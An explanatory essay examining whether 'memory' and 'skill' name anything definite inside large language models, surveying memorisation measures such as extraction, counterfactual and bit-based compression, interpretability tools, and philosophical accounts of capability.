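# Whether "memory" and "skill" are well-defined in large language models, and why their mechanisms are hard to identify

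## What people mean by memory and skill in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Engineers, judges and journalists say that the models memorise books, know facts and have skills. These words come from talk about people, where they already had several meanings, and they have gained a few more since people began using them for models.

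A current language model can easily repeat a much-copied passage word for word, such as the opening of a famous speech. It can also continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and answer 95 when someone asks for 36 + 59. Most people would attribute the passage and the capital to memory and the sum to skill. It is far from obvious whether this division matches anything inside the model, and understanding why requires knowing roughly what the model does.

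### From text to the next token

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software outside the model picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the calculation again.

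The calculation uses two kinds of numbers. Training sets the weights, or parameters, which then stay fixed while people use the model. The activations are temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular input. The word "Paris" does not occur in "The capital of France is", so the information must come from the weights. But the weights do nothing until an input arrives, and the preference for "Paris" exists only as a pattern of activations on that input.

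Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the field that tries to work out how such networks compute their outputs. They describe the running vector at each position, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head compares a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at the positions it can draw on, and copies over a mixture of their "value" vectors, with the best matches counting for most. Its MLP layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one table of weights to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of them, and multiplies by another table to get back to the original length. The entries in the longer list are the neurons. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual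 stream that enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The final vector is the sum of the starting vector and whatever each component added, so it makes sense to ask which components supplied "Paris", though the answer may not be short. Later components work on what earlier ones added, and a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore suspect that networks use distributed representations, in which each item uses many components, and those components are shared among many items.

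Training repeats next-token prediction over an enormous amount of text. At each step, an optimisation procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. The same rule adjusts the same weights for a line of a speech, a sentence about France and a worked sum, with no label marking which is a fact to store and which is an exercise to learn from.

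### Memory in the weights, in the prompt and outside the model

*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes one definition of "memory" that engineers can use: a persistent state that is written during training or use, that the system can later address, and that has stable effects on the output. The paper then sorts memories by where they are stored.

Parametric memory is information from training that is stored in the weights and that the model can use without finding it in the prompt. Contextual memory is the text in the context window (the tokens the model can process at one time), together with the activations the model computes from it. If a user pastes in a contract and asks about clause 7, the model answers from this text and no weights change. External memory is stored outside the network, in document collections and databases that software can search.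 Zhang and colleagues add "procedural/episodic" memory, which consists of records of earlier sessions that let an agent (a model that acts through software tools) continue a long project. A chatbot often "remembers" a user's allergy from last month in roughly this way, with software saving a note and later pasting it into the prompt.

The line between external and contextual memory is unclear. Many products search a document store and put the results in the model's context before it answers. Zhang and colleagues say the field has no consensus on which kind of memory those documents are, and that such basic confusions make experiments impossible to compare. One could reasonably call a document external until the software retrieves it and contextual afterwards, but then a test of what a model "remembers" means little unless the tester says whether search was on. Zhang and colleagues propose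 asking a model the same questions separately with its weights alone, with a fixed offline collection, and with live retrieval.

A larger problem is that their definition is too broad. It covers both weights, which last as long as the model, and caches, which vanish when a conversation ends, so the word "persistent" excludes very little. It also covers whatever in the weights lets a model add 36 and 59, since that was also written during training and has a stable effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues try to distinguish ability from memory by describing ability as an algorithmic process that the model often loads while it runs. But if the process is loaded from the weights, their definition counts it as memory too.

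"Memorisation", a narrower term than "memory", means that a model retains information about particular training examples beyond what it could infer from general patterns, though researchers disagree about how to define this precisely.

### Scores, capabilities, circuits and files

"Skill" is less well defined than "memory". In its loosest use, it means a reusable ability to do a kind of task, including instances that did not occur in training, and people use the word for at least four different things.

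In the sense that is easiest to measure, a model has a skill if it scores well on a test. For example, a model gets 98 of 100 additions right, and its makers report that it can add. But scores also depend on the set-up, sometimes drastically. In *SkVM*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash on a workday-scheduling task in different agent harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). It scored 100 in one harness and 0 in another, where longer instructions led it to produce one malformed label that made the whole output unreadable.

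Nobody would conclude that the model had lost the ability to schedule. People who resist that conclusion are thinking of a capability, which is what a model would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, whether or not it succeeds on a given test. This is closer to the ordinary sense of skill, but it depends mostly on which conditions count as suitable.

Researchers who look inside networks often use "memory" or "skill" to mean a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out one task. In practice, as Barez and colleagues explain, these researchers define a capability by a set of test prompts and count its circuit as found if it recovers the model's performance on that set. The circuit they find therefore depends on the prompts they chose. Even on those prompts, Barez and colleagues report, a circuit typically accounts for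 only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

Since late 2025, "skill" has also meant a folder of instructions for an agent. Anthropic introduced this format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* and published it as an open standard two months later. Each folder contains a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and plain-language instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. According to the standard's site, Agent Skills, an agent loads only the names and descriptions at startup. When a task matches a skill, the agent loads the full instructions into its context window and follows them, running any attached code if needed. One early example explains how to fill in PDF forms.

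Chen and colleagues counted more than 118,000 of these skill files on two distribution platforms by April 2026. Installing one doesn't change a model's weights, and it doesn't reliably give the model an ability. Across the eight models they tested, adding skill files made performance worse on 15 per cent of tasks. The figure was 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3-30B. For example, one file for making slides recommends a JavaScript library. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 with the file. A small model, devstral-small, scored 95 without the file, using a different library. When given the file, it treated the recommended library as a command-line program and repeatedly ran the wrong commands.

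A skill file is text that software puts into the context window, so it counts as contextual memory under Zhang and colleagues' definition. When someone asks whether an agent's success came from memory or from skill, both words may refer to the same file.

### Where the words come from

Anthropic describes the contents of these folders as "procedural knowledge". The history of the phrase begins with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) distinguished knowing-that, the knowledge of facts, from knowing-how, the knowledge a person shows by doing something well. Ryle rejected the idea that knowing-how is just knowing-that applied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his best-known argument, a regress: if acting intelligently always required first consulting a truth intelligently, each act of consulting would require an earlier one, and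 nobody could ever start. It also gives a simpler objection, in which a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this but still doesn't know how to swim.

Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, reply that the beginner knows the truth in the wrong form. They hold that knowing how to swim means representing the way of swimming practically, as steps one can already carry out, much as a computer program breaks a task into operations the machine can execute. Critics find these "practical modes of presentation" obscure, or suspect that they are just knowing-how under another name. For both Ryle and the intellectualists, a page of instructions is not yet a skill. The slide-making file, for example, held correct advice that devstral-small could not use.

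Psychologists adapted Ryle's distinction from knowledge to memory, which they divided into declarative memory, for facts and events, and procedural memory. According to *The Role of the Thalamus in Declarative and Procedural Linguistic Memory Processes*, procedural memory at first included skills, priming and conditioning, but later only habits and skills. There are many other kinds of human memory. The review *State-Dependent Memory* notes that memory "is not a unitary concept" and lists thirteen kinds, followed by "and more". Engineers have not kept to the psychologists' categories. Episodic memory, the memory of events, is a kind of declarative memory, yet Zhang and colleagues join it to "procedural" with a slash.

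The evidence for two separate systems in the brain came largely from one patient, H.M. To relieve his severe epilepsy, surgeons had removed the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue from both sides of his brain, and afterwards he could not form new memories of facts or events. But over ten trials he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire, who cited Ryle in 1980, and many later researchers concluded from such cases that people can learn new skills even when their memory for facts is impaired.

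Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, think this reads too much into the case of H.M., who needed fresh instructions before he could begin the task. They argue that what improved without factual memory was his "motor acuity", the precision of a movement once a person has selected it, and that a skill such as tennis also requires knowledge of which movement to select. The objection is a good one, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that factual knowledge is never the whole of a skill, which Stanley and Krakauer accept. Anyone who applies the distinction between memory for facts and skill to a network is therefore using one that is still disputed even for humans.

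### Why the three cases resist sorting

A language model that produces a heavily repeated passage from a short cue may be remembering it, since training tends to store such text in the weights. But the output also depends on the context window, where a tester usually supplies the opening words, and these influence everything that follows. If the passage already appears earlier in the prompt, attention heads can simply copy it. Some text, such as a list of the months, is so predictable that a model might continue it correctly without having stored any particular copy.

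The fact that Paris is the capital of France is hard to classify as either memory or skill. Countless pages mention it, so it is hardly the memory of a single training example. A model that has learned the fact in any useful sense should also produce it in other wordings, in French, or in the middle of a travel plan, which resembles a skill. But "The capital of France is Paris" is also a common string of words, and a model could complete it as it completes a proverb.

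A model may answer 36 + 59 from memory, even though addition seems to require skill. Two-digit numbers form only 8,100 ordered pairs, few enough for a large network to store every answer, and this sum may well occur in the training text. The model might instead calculate the answer by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, but this procedure also relies on remembering that 6 and 9 make 15. Both methods give 95, so an observer can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

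### Looking inside: probes, ablation and patching

A model's outputs aren't enough to determine whether it is using memory or skill, so researchers examine its activations. They have three basic tools, and Barez and colleagues describe the limits of each.

Probing means training a small classifier to predict some property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict from the activations at the word "France" that the country's capital is Paris, those activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. A powerful enough probe can also learn the answers itself, so careful studies also train the probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

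Ablation means switching a component off, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and observing what the model can no longer do. It is comparable to H.M.'s surgery. If the model stops outputting "Paris", the component mattered for that prompt. But the component may have contributed to the answer even if the output doesn't change, because other parts of the network can carry the same information.

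Activation patching is more delicate. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations of one component, then runs it on "The capital of Italy is" and puts the saved activations in place of the new ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carried information that the model uses to choose the capital. In general the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is

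$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ the activations that the researcher puts in, and $M$ a measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. Both the replacement and the measure are the researcher's choice. A large effect also leaves open how many other routes lead to the same answer: Barez and colleagues use "This MLP retrieves factual knowledge about Paris" as their example of a finding that may be true and still leave out much of the mechanism, that is, the parts and interactions that together produce the behaviour.

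### Three tests for a well-defined term

The words "memory" and "skill" can be useful even if they don't name anything definite in a network. We can use three tests to decide whether they do.

A term meets the agreement criterion if reasonable ways of measuring it give the same result. "The larger of two cities" can fail this test when one city has more people within its official limits and the other has more in its whole urban area. Memorisation passes if different sound methods of checking for it identify the same passages as memorised.

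A term is independent if whether it applies doesn't depend on the observer's choices. "Weed" is not independent, even if gardeners agree perfectly about which plants are weeds, because the classification depends on what the gardener wants to grow. "Skill" isn't independent either if a model has a skill under one choice of prompt, harness or pass mark but lacks it under another equally defensible one.

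Common mechanism means that cases that share a name also share an internal cause. Jade is the standard counterexample. Jewellers used the word for what turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in chemistry. Similarly, reciting the speech and recalling the capital of France might both deserve to be called memory but come about in quite different ways inside the network. Recalling the capital and working out the sum might share most of their mechanism, even though we would ordinarily call one memory and the other skill.

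## Memory defined by what can be measured from outside

Many researchers define memorisation by a test. Under such a definition, a model has memorised a passage if a specified procedure, run on that model and passage, gives a specified result. Applying the definition doesn't require looking inside the network or deciding how closely its recitation resembles a person's.

The best argument for this view is that people can repeat a test and compare the results. Two laboratories that run the same procedure on the same weights should get the same answer, and a developer can compare this year's model with last year's. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that developers already publish such figures when they release models. The tests have also given consistent results, which suggests that they measure something real.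 Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, survey many studies in which larger models memorised more. They also describe one in which a model trained on data with many duplicates generated ten times as much memorised text as a model trained on cleaned data.

Researchers have proposed many of these procedures, which can give conflicting results for the same model and text.

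### Extraction from a prefix

The most common test goes back to Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who tried it on GPT-2 in 2021. A tester splits a training text $z$ into a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $k$ tokens, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it produces the suffix exactly. In the notation of Hayes and colleagues, $f$ is the model and $g$ is the rule for picking a token from its probabilities. The text is extractable if

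$$(g \circ f)^k(z_{1:a}) = z_{1:a+k},$$

where the exponent stands for $k$ rounds of predicting a token and adding it to the text. Most testers use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the outcome is the same every time. Carlini and colleagues later used prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and checked the next 50. Another common version uses 32 and 32. Longer prefixes make extraction more likely, so a passage can fail the test with one prefix length and pass it with another.

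Suppose a model gives each of the 50 tokens in a suffix a probability of 0.9. No other token can then have more than 0.1, so greedy decoding picks the right token every time and the passage counts as memorised.

### Sampling the same prompt many times

Chatbots usually sample tokens instead of decoding greedily, so a token with probability 0.9 comes out nine times in ten. The chance of producing the whole suffix in one try, $p_z$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For the passage above, it is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.00515$, or about once in 194 tries.

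Hayes and colleagues turn this into a definition. The chance of missing the suffix in all of $n$ independent tries is $(1-p_z)^n$. A text is $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ tries produce it at least once with probability $p$ or more:

$$1-(1-p_z)^n \ge p, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

The example passage has an even chance of appearing at least once in 135 tries, and a 90 per cent chance in 446. The tester can calculate this without running the tries, because one pass of the text through the model gives all the probabilities needed. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation on 250 Wikipedia texts by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the results matched. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the definition to models that fill in a text over several steps, by multiplying together each token's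 probability at the step where the model recovers it.

Greedy decoding can also miss text that sampling finds easily. In one case from Hayes and colleagues, a 12-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family (open models whose training data is public) ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row but second for the next, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens produced the whole suffix with probability 16.2 per cent, or about one try in six. This text therefore fails the greedy test even though sampling produces it far more often than the example passage, which passes.

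The same happens with whole collections of text. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 examples from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, while sampling with a very large number of tries would extract 9.04 per cent. With few tries, sampling extracts less than greedy decoding. If a text counts as extracted only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, sampling needs more than 17 tries to match the greedy rate. The choice of test can also change which of two models has memorised more. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every number of tries.

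A model given enough tries could eventually produce a text by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 emails that the model had not trained on, taken from a dataset for spam classification. After 500,000 tries, with $p$ at 0.9, the rate was 0.3 per cent for these unseen emails and 4.4 per cent for the Enron emails. The two collections may differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but style alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

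The exact-match requirement is also optional. Hayes and colleagues give a looser version that accepts any output within a distance $\epsilon$ of the suffix. This would catch a copy with a few changed words, but the tester must also choose $\epsilon$.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the text

An extraction test can't distinguish recitation from good prediction. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1000. Many models can do this whether or not they trained on that exact text, so they would easily pass an extraction test on it.

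Counterfactual memorisation is an attempt to remove this problem. Vitaly Feldman introduced the idea for classifiers, and Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues adapted it to language models. It is the difference between how well models do on a text when it was in their training data and how well they do when it wasn't. If $M(D)$ is a model trained on dataset $D$, and $A$ measures its performance on text $x$, then

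$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{D \ni x}\big[A(M(D),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D \not\ni x}\big[A(M(D),x)\big].$$

The averages are over many possible datasets. Retraining a large model for every text would take far too much computation, so researchers train fewer models and leave a whole batch of texts out of each one's training data.

Ghosh and colleagues use a version that follows a single training run. They measure performance by the loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. With $D'$ for the dataset without text $s$, and $e$ for the epoch (the number of passes over the data so far), the score is

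$$\mathrm{mem}^{\mathrm{cf}}(s,e) = \frac{\mathrm{loss}(M_e(D'),s)-\mathrm{loss}(M_e(D),s)}{\mathrm{loss}(M_e(D'),s)}.$$

In the running example, the trained model's loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. If a model trained without the passage gives each token a probability of 0.2, its loss is about 1.609, and the score is 0.93 out of 1.

They also propose a stricter measure, contextual memorisation. They ask the reader to imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed much of it anyway and so relies less on memory. The fair comparison, they argue, is with the best that a model could do by learning the language from everything except the text in question. They therefore replace the loss of the model without the text at epoch $e$ with its lowest loss at any epoch:

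$$\mathrm{mem}^{\mathrm{ctx}}(s,e) = \frac{\min_{e^*}\mathrm{loss}(M_{e^*}(D'),s)-\mathrm{loss}(M_e(D),s)}{\min_{e^*}\mathrm{loss}(M_{e^*}(D'),s)}.$$

If the model trained without the passage gives the passage's tokens a probability of 0.2 now but gave them 0.3 at its best epoch, the contextual score is 0.91. Even this measure takes a lot of compute, because it requires retraining for each text. In most of their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues instead used the loss on an unseen text of similar frequency.

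### Short prompts and bits

Two other definitions treat memorisation as compression. Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) search for the shortest prompt that makes the model output a text $x$. They count the text as memorised if this prompt, $p^*$, is shorter than the text, that is, if

$$\frac{|x|}{|p^*|} > 1.$$

The limit on prompt length is needed because a carefully optimised prompt can make a model output almost any string. If a ten-token prompt produces a 50-token passage, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 5. The usual 50-token prefix gives a ratio of only 1, so a passage may be extractable without any evidence of compression. Short prompts are also hard to search for, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

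Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a short prompt is no guarantee of memorisation either. "Repeat cat 1000 times" is much shorter than its output. They prefer to measure compression in bits, using a standard result from information theory: if a model gives a text probability $p$, an efficient code based on that model can store the text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. They compare the code length under a reference model $\theta$, which stands for general knowledge of the language, with the code length when the trained model $\hat\theta$ is available too. The difference is what they call unintended memorisation:

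$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x) = -\log_2 p(x\mid\theta) + \log_2 \max\{p(x\mid\hat\theta),\,p(x\mid\theta)\}.$$

The formula uses a maximum because the code can use whichever model predicts the text better, so the score is never negative. If the reference model assigns each token of the example passage a probability of 0.2, the passage takes about 116 bits to store. The trained model assigns each token a probability of 0.9, which reduces this to about 7.6 bits, so it has memorised about 108 bits.

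For a counting sequence, by contrast, the trained model may well give each token a probability of 0.9 or more, but the reference model will too, so almost no bits count as memorised. Morris and colleagues make the same point with a training text that asks for $2^{100}$ and gives the 31-digit answer. Nearly all extraction tests would class the answer as highly memorised, although a model that is good at arithmetic could work it out.

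### How many bits a model can hold

The same method can estimate how much a model can memorise in total. To rule out generalisation, Morris and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of random tokens, where no token helps to predict another. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and a 64-token sequence carried 704. The models used the GPT-2 design and had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They trained each model from scratch on datasets of increasing size, with five random seeds for each size. They then subtracted each dataset's code length under the trained model from the dataset's true information content.

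The models memorised small datasets completely. Once a dataset was large enough, the total amount they memorised stopped growing, and Morris and colleagues took this maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25.1 million bits, the content of some 36,000 random sequences. Across all the models, the estimate was about 3.6 bits per parameter, although individual models ranged from roughly 2.9 to 3.9. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorising. These estimates are lower bounds, since training may not find the weights that would store the most. An earlier estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, using a different method, was about 2 bits per parameter.

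If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for much larger models, which is a considerable extrapolation, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would give it a capacity of about 0.002 bits per training token. It could have stored only a tiny part of its training text word for word. But the storage can be very uneven. In a small model they trained on real text, the most memorised passages tended to contain rare words, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. The estimate is an average over the whole network, so it doesn't imply that any particular weight holds 3.6 bits of any particular text.

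### Where the definitions disagree

The table compares the example passage with a counting sequence of the same length. The trained model gives every token of both texts a probability of 0.9. Models that did not train on them give 0.2 per token for the passage (0.3 at their best epoch) and 0.9 for the counting sequence.

| Measure | Example passage | Counting sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction with greedy decoding | memorised | memorised |
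| Sampling, 10 tries, $p = 0.5$ | not memorised | not memorised |
| Sampling, 500 tries, $p = 0.9$ | memorised | memorised |
| Counterfactual score | 0.93 | 0 |
| Contextual score | 0.91 | 0 |
| Adversarial compression | depends on the shortest prompt | memorised: a short instruction to count is enough |
| Bits relative to a reference model | about 108 | 0 |

Few of these measures have a fixed order, but Ghosh and colleagues proved that contextual memorisation never begins earlier than counterfactual memorisation and never has a higher score. Both scores have the form $1 - l/t$, where $l$ is the loss of the model trained on the text and $t$ is the threshold that $l$ must fall below. The contextual measure sets $t$ to the lowest loss over all epochs, while the counterfactual measure uses the loss at the current epoch. The contextual $t$ is therefore never larger, so the contextual score is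 never higher.

Greedy extraction is the special case of the probabilistic definition in which $n$ and $p$ are both 1 and the decoding is greedy. With ordinary sampling, neither definition implies the other, as shown by the texts that come out once in 194 tries and once in six. Morris and colleagues proved that if the texts in a dataset are independent samples, the total memorisation of the individual texts is at most the memorisation of the whole dataset, which can't exceed the information in the model.

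Different measures of memorisation can rank the same strings in opposite orders. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on an artificial language, whose strings of digits follow fixed rules, and tracked three strings that occurred with different frequencies. They compared their counterfactual and contextual measures with a simple "recollection" test, which counts a string as memorised once its loss falls below 0.2. By that test, the model memorised the most frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the others at epochs 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures gave the opposite order. The most frequent string shared more of its rules with the rest of the data, so a model could predict it quite well without having trained on it, and the threshold for counting it as memorised was therefore stricter under these two measures.

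The same experiments included a less predictable language. When the model was best at predicting new strings in that language, no training strings counted as memorised under the recollection test, but nearly all did under the other two measures. A researcher asking whether models must memorise to generalise would therefore get opposite answers from the same training run, depending on the measure.

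Membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data, gives yet another result. In some of the small models that Morris and colleagues trained, it scored 0.97 out of 1 although the extraction rate was zero, so training had left a clear trace of texts that the models could not reproduce.

### The trouble with reference models

Extraction detects the plainest case of memorisation, a famous speech that the model can recite word for word, but the measures that use a comparison have trouble with it. Any reference model trained on a large part of the web can probably recite the speech too, so it scores close to zero bits. The counterfactual score depends on how many copies the tester removes, because removing one of thousands changes nothing and removing all of them changes a great deal. Ghosh and colleagues removed every copy in their three-string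 experiment, which is easy in an artificial language but very hard on the web, where a speech also appears in quotations and near-copies.

Morris and colleagues could accept the low score. Their reference model is supposed to approximate the real distribution of text, and a much-quoted speech is part of what people write, so predicting it would count as knowing the language. This position is consistent, but it means that the more often people quote a speech, the less of it a model can memorise, which isn't what people normally mean by "memorise".

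This problem affects a study by Ghosh and colleagues. They took 10,000 strings that a one-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised according to an extraction test, and gave them to OLMo-1B, a model trained on a different dataset. OLMo reproduced 52 per cent of them with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and on 38.5 per cent it did as well as Pythia or better. The researchers conclude that these strings are predictable from context and that extraction tests greatly exaggerate memorisation. This is convincing for many of their examples, such as lists of consecutive dates or numbered variables. But their examples also include a passage from the Book of Acts and the notice for a common software licence. Both texts are widespread on the web and were very likely in both datasets, so OLMo may have reproduced them because it had memorised them too.

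These measures also fail to distinguish remembering that Paris is the capital of France from calculating 36 + 59. An extraction test with a one-token suffix would count both "Paris" and "95" as memorised. Measures that compare models trained with and without a given example would score both near zero, because removing any one page about France or any one worked sum makes almost no difference to the model.

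### Recite, reconstruct, recollect

Another response to these difficulties is to keep the extraction test and sort the texts that pass it. USVSN Sai Prashanth and colleagues (2024) sorted texts for which Pythia models, given 32 tokens, reproduce the next 32 exactly. If a text has more than five copies in the training data, the model "recites" it. If it has five or fewer but follows a repeating or incrementing pattern, such as a numbered list, the model "reconstructs" it. Any other text is "recollected", which would mean the model memorised it after seeing it only a few times.

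The rules use only the text and its number of copies, although the class names suggest three different processes. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tested whether the classes correspond to anything inside the network. For each text, they recorded the attention weights, which show how strongly each of the 64 positions draws on each earlier one. They then trained small image-recognition networks to predict a text's class from these weights alone. They scored each set of classes by the lowest F1 score among its classes. A class's F1 score combines the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are correct with the share of the class's members that it finds.

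The three classes, together with a fourth for texts the model hadn't memorised, scored 64.7 per cent. The weak class was "recollect". Of 144,000 predictions for recollected texts, the classifiers labelled 25,348 as reconstructed and 13,666 as recited. Dentan and colleagues then tried 53 other schemes. The best scored 89.0 per cent and had three classes: not memorised, "guess" and "recall". A memorised text is a "guess" if it follows a pattern or if its suffix overlaps heavily with its prefix, and "recall" otherwise. Fewer classes are easier to tell apart, but this scheme still led after the researchers corrected for chance.

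The number of copies plays no part in the winning scheme. A scheme that kept the original rule for reconstruction but merged the other two memorised classes scored 87.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from dropping the five-copy threshold. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews causal experiments that support the same conclusion. In them, verbatim memorisation needed a fair amount of repetition, and apparent memorisation after a single exposure often turned out to be the reconstruction of a template or a frequent pattern.

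It is less certain that "guess" and "recall" are two mechanisms. Repetitive text produces diagonal stripes in the attention weights because its parts resemble each other, and the definition of "guess" selects repetitive text. The classifiers may therefore be recognising a property of the text more than a way of remembering it. Biderman and colleagues describe a general open problem in interpreting networks, which is how to separate structure that comes from the input from structure that reflects the model's processing. Dentan and colleagues' experiments also cover only Pythia models and leave out the MLP layers. Still, they are evidence against a common mechanism for all text that passes an extraction test, and they suggest that the obvious way of dividing that text into categories was wrong.

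### Different measures for different purposes

Defenders of outside tests can reasonably reply that the measures disagree because people measure memorisation for different reasons. Someone worried about privacy wants to know whether a model can reveal a phone number. An attacker can often check a credit card number once the model has produced it, so one success in a thousand tries may do harm. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values for $n$ and $p$, because a risk that is acceptable for stock phrases may be unacceptable for personal data. In a copyright dispute, the main concern may be whether the model produces a protected passage at all, even if many other models could too. Courts also have to decide what such an output implies about the weights. A scientist who studies learning needs to subtract whatever the model could have predicted anyway. Ghosh and colleagues, who invented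 the contextual measure, decline to call it better than the counterfactual one because, they say, one is for detecting overfitting and the other for privacy risks.

The reply is correct within limits, but it means that "Has the model memorised this passage?" is an incomplete question. Two careful testers will agree on whether a passage is "extractable from its first 50 tokens with probability 0.9 in 500 samples". The word "memorised" alone fails the tests of agreement and independence, which this longer description passes because it states the observer's choices. Accepting the reply also means giving up any claim about a common mechanism, since a measure can be ideal for a privacy audit while grouping texts that the network produces in unrelated ways.

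Naming a purpose also doesn't always settle which measure to use. Hayes et al. and Ghosh et al. both discuss privacy and criticise the usual extraction test. Hayes et al. warn that it can badly underestimate how much training text a persistent user could extract. But Ghosh et al. argue that it overstates the danger, having found no sensitive personal information in the memorised strings they inspected.

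## Skill defined by what can be measured from outside

Researchers can also define skill by tests, which are as easy to repeat as extraction tests. But a score applies only to the set-up tested. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, passed the scheduling task in one harness and failed it in another. People who say that a model can add, however, expect it to handle wordings and numbers that weren't in the test.

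### Competence and performance

Following Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish competence, a person's underlying ability, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction to models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He still has this ability when poor light causes him to make mistakes.

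For a language model, the equivalents of the lighting are what Harding and Sharadin call background conditions: the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking tokens, and how software splits the text into tokens. They identify the model with the function its weights compute, so these conditions can vary while the model stays the same. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adopt the idea and add the model's tools and token budget to the conditions evaluators should report.

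This suggests defining a model as able to do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning researchers use something like this definition, and that it is too generous. Kevin may just be recognising the vases in the test because he has seen them all before, with their labels. Or he may be picking out the most battered ones, which happen to be the forgeries. Similar things happen with models. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of logical inference largely through shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. In another study, researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard dataset of causes and effects.

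### What "trying" means for a model

Their solution adapts an old idea about human abilities, that people can do something if they would succeed if they tried. For a model $M$, a task $X$, background conditions $B$ and test questions $q$, it becomes

$$M \text{ can do } X \iff \text{for some } B,\ \text{reliably across } q:\ \ \mathrm{try}_B(q) \Rightarrow \mathrm{succeed}_B(q).$$

For Harding and Sharadin, a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This doesn't require the model to have a will or intentions. They propose testing whether the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

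Suppose a tester asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when "the sum of 23 and 34" replaces "23 + 34". If the prompt also includes an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still right, but it stays at 57 when the numbers change, so it is no evidence that the model can add. A model that gives the wrong answers 85 for 36 + 59 and 86 for 37 + 59, however the questions are worded, is probably adding without carrying.

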